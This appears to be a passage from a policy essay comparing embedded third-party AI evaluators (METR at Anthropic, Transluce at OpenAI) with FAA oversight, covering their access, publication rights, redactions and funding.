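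In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been removed. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and how much is missing, but can't check its reasoning.

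The evaluators can publicly disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts. They take no payment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. They can't publish results about models used only inside the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. Transluce says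 this access is not comparable to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The company replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the program a broken promise but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

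| | FAA | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reports required by law | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and transcripts |
| Publication | Publishes its orders | No company veto; some redactions | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to refuse or reduce permission | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. He is right that METR lacks independent authority, but evaluators who can publish a disagreement still make it harder for a company to hide a problem, and regulators could later use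 what the evaluators learn.

Funding evaluators independently is another difficulty. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Anthropic is paying its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, although it says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Aircraft manufacturers paid for most of the tests behind ETOPS, but they didn't pay the FAA to judge the results.

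All these arrangements focus on the developer, but most of the evidence about the invoice agent would be in the payment records of the 30 companies using it, which no embedded evaluator collects. A bank already handles every payment, so it could enforce the limits and require error reports as a condition of service. But it can't see how the developer trained the model, so it would need an evaluator's findings to judge whether an error at one company threatened the other 29.
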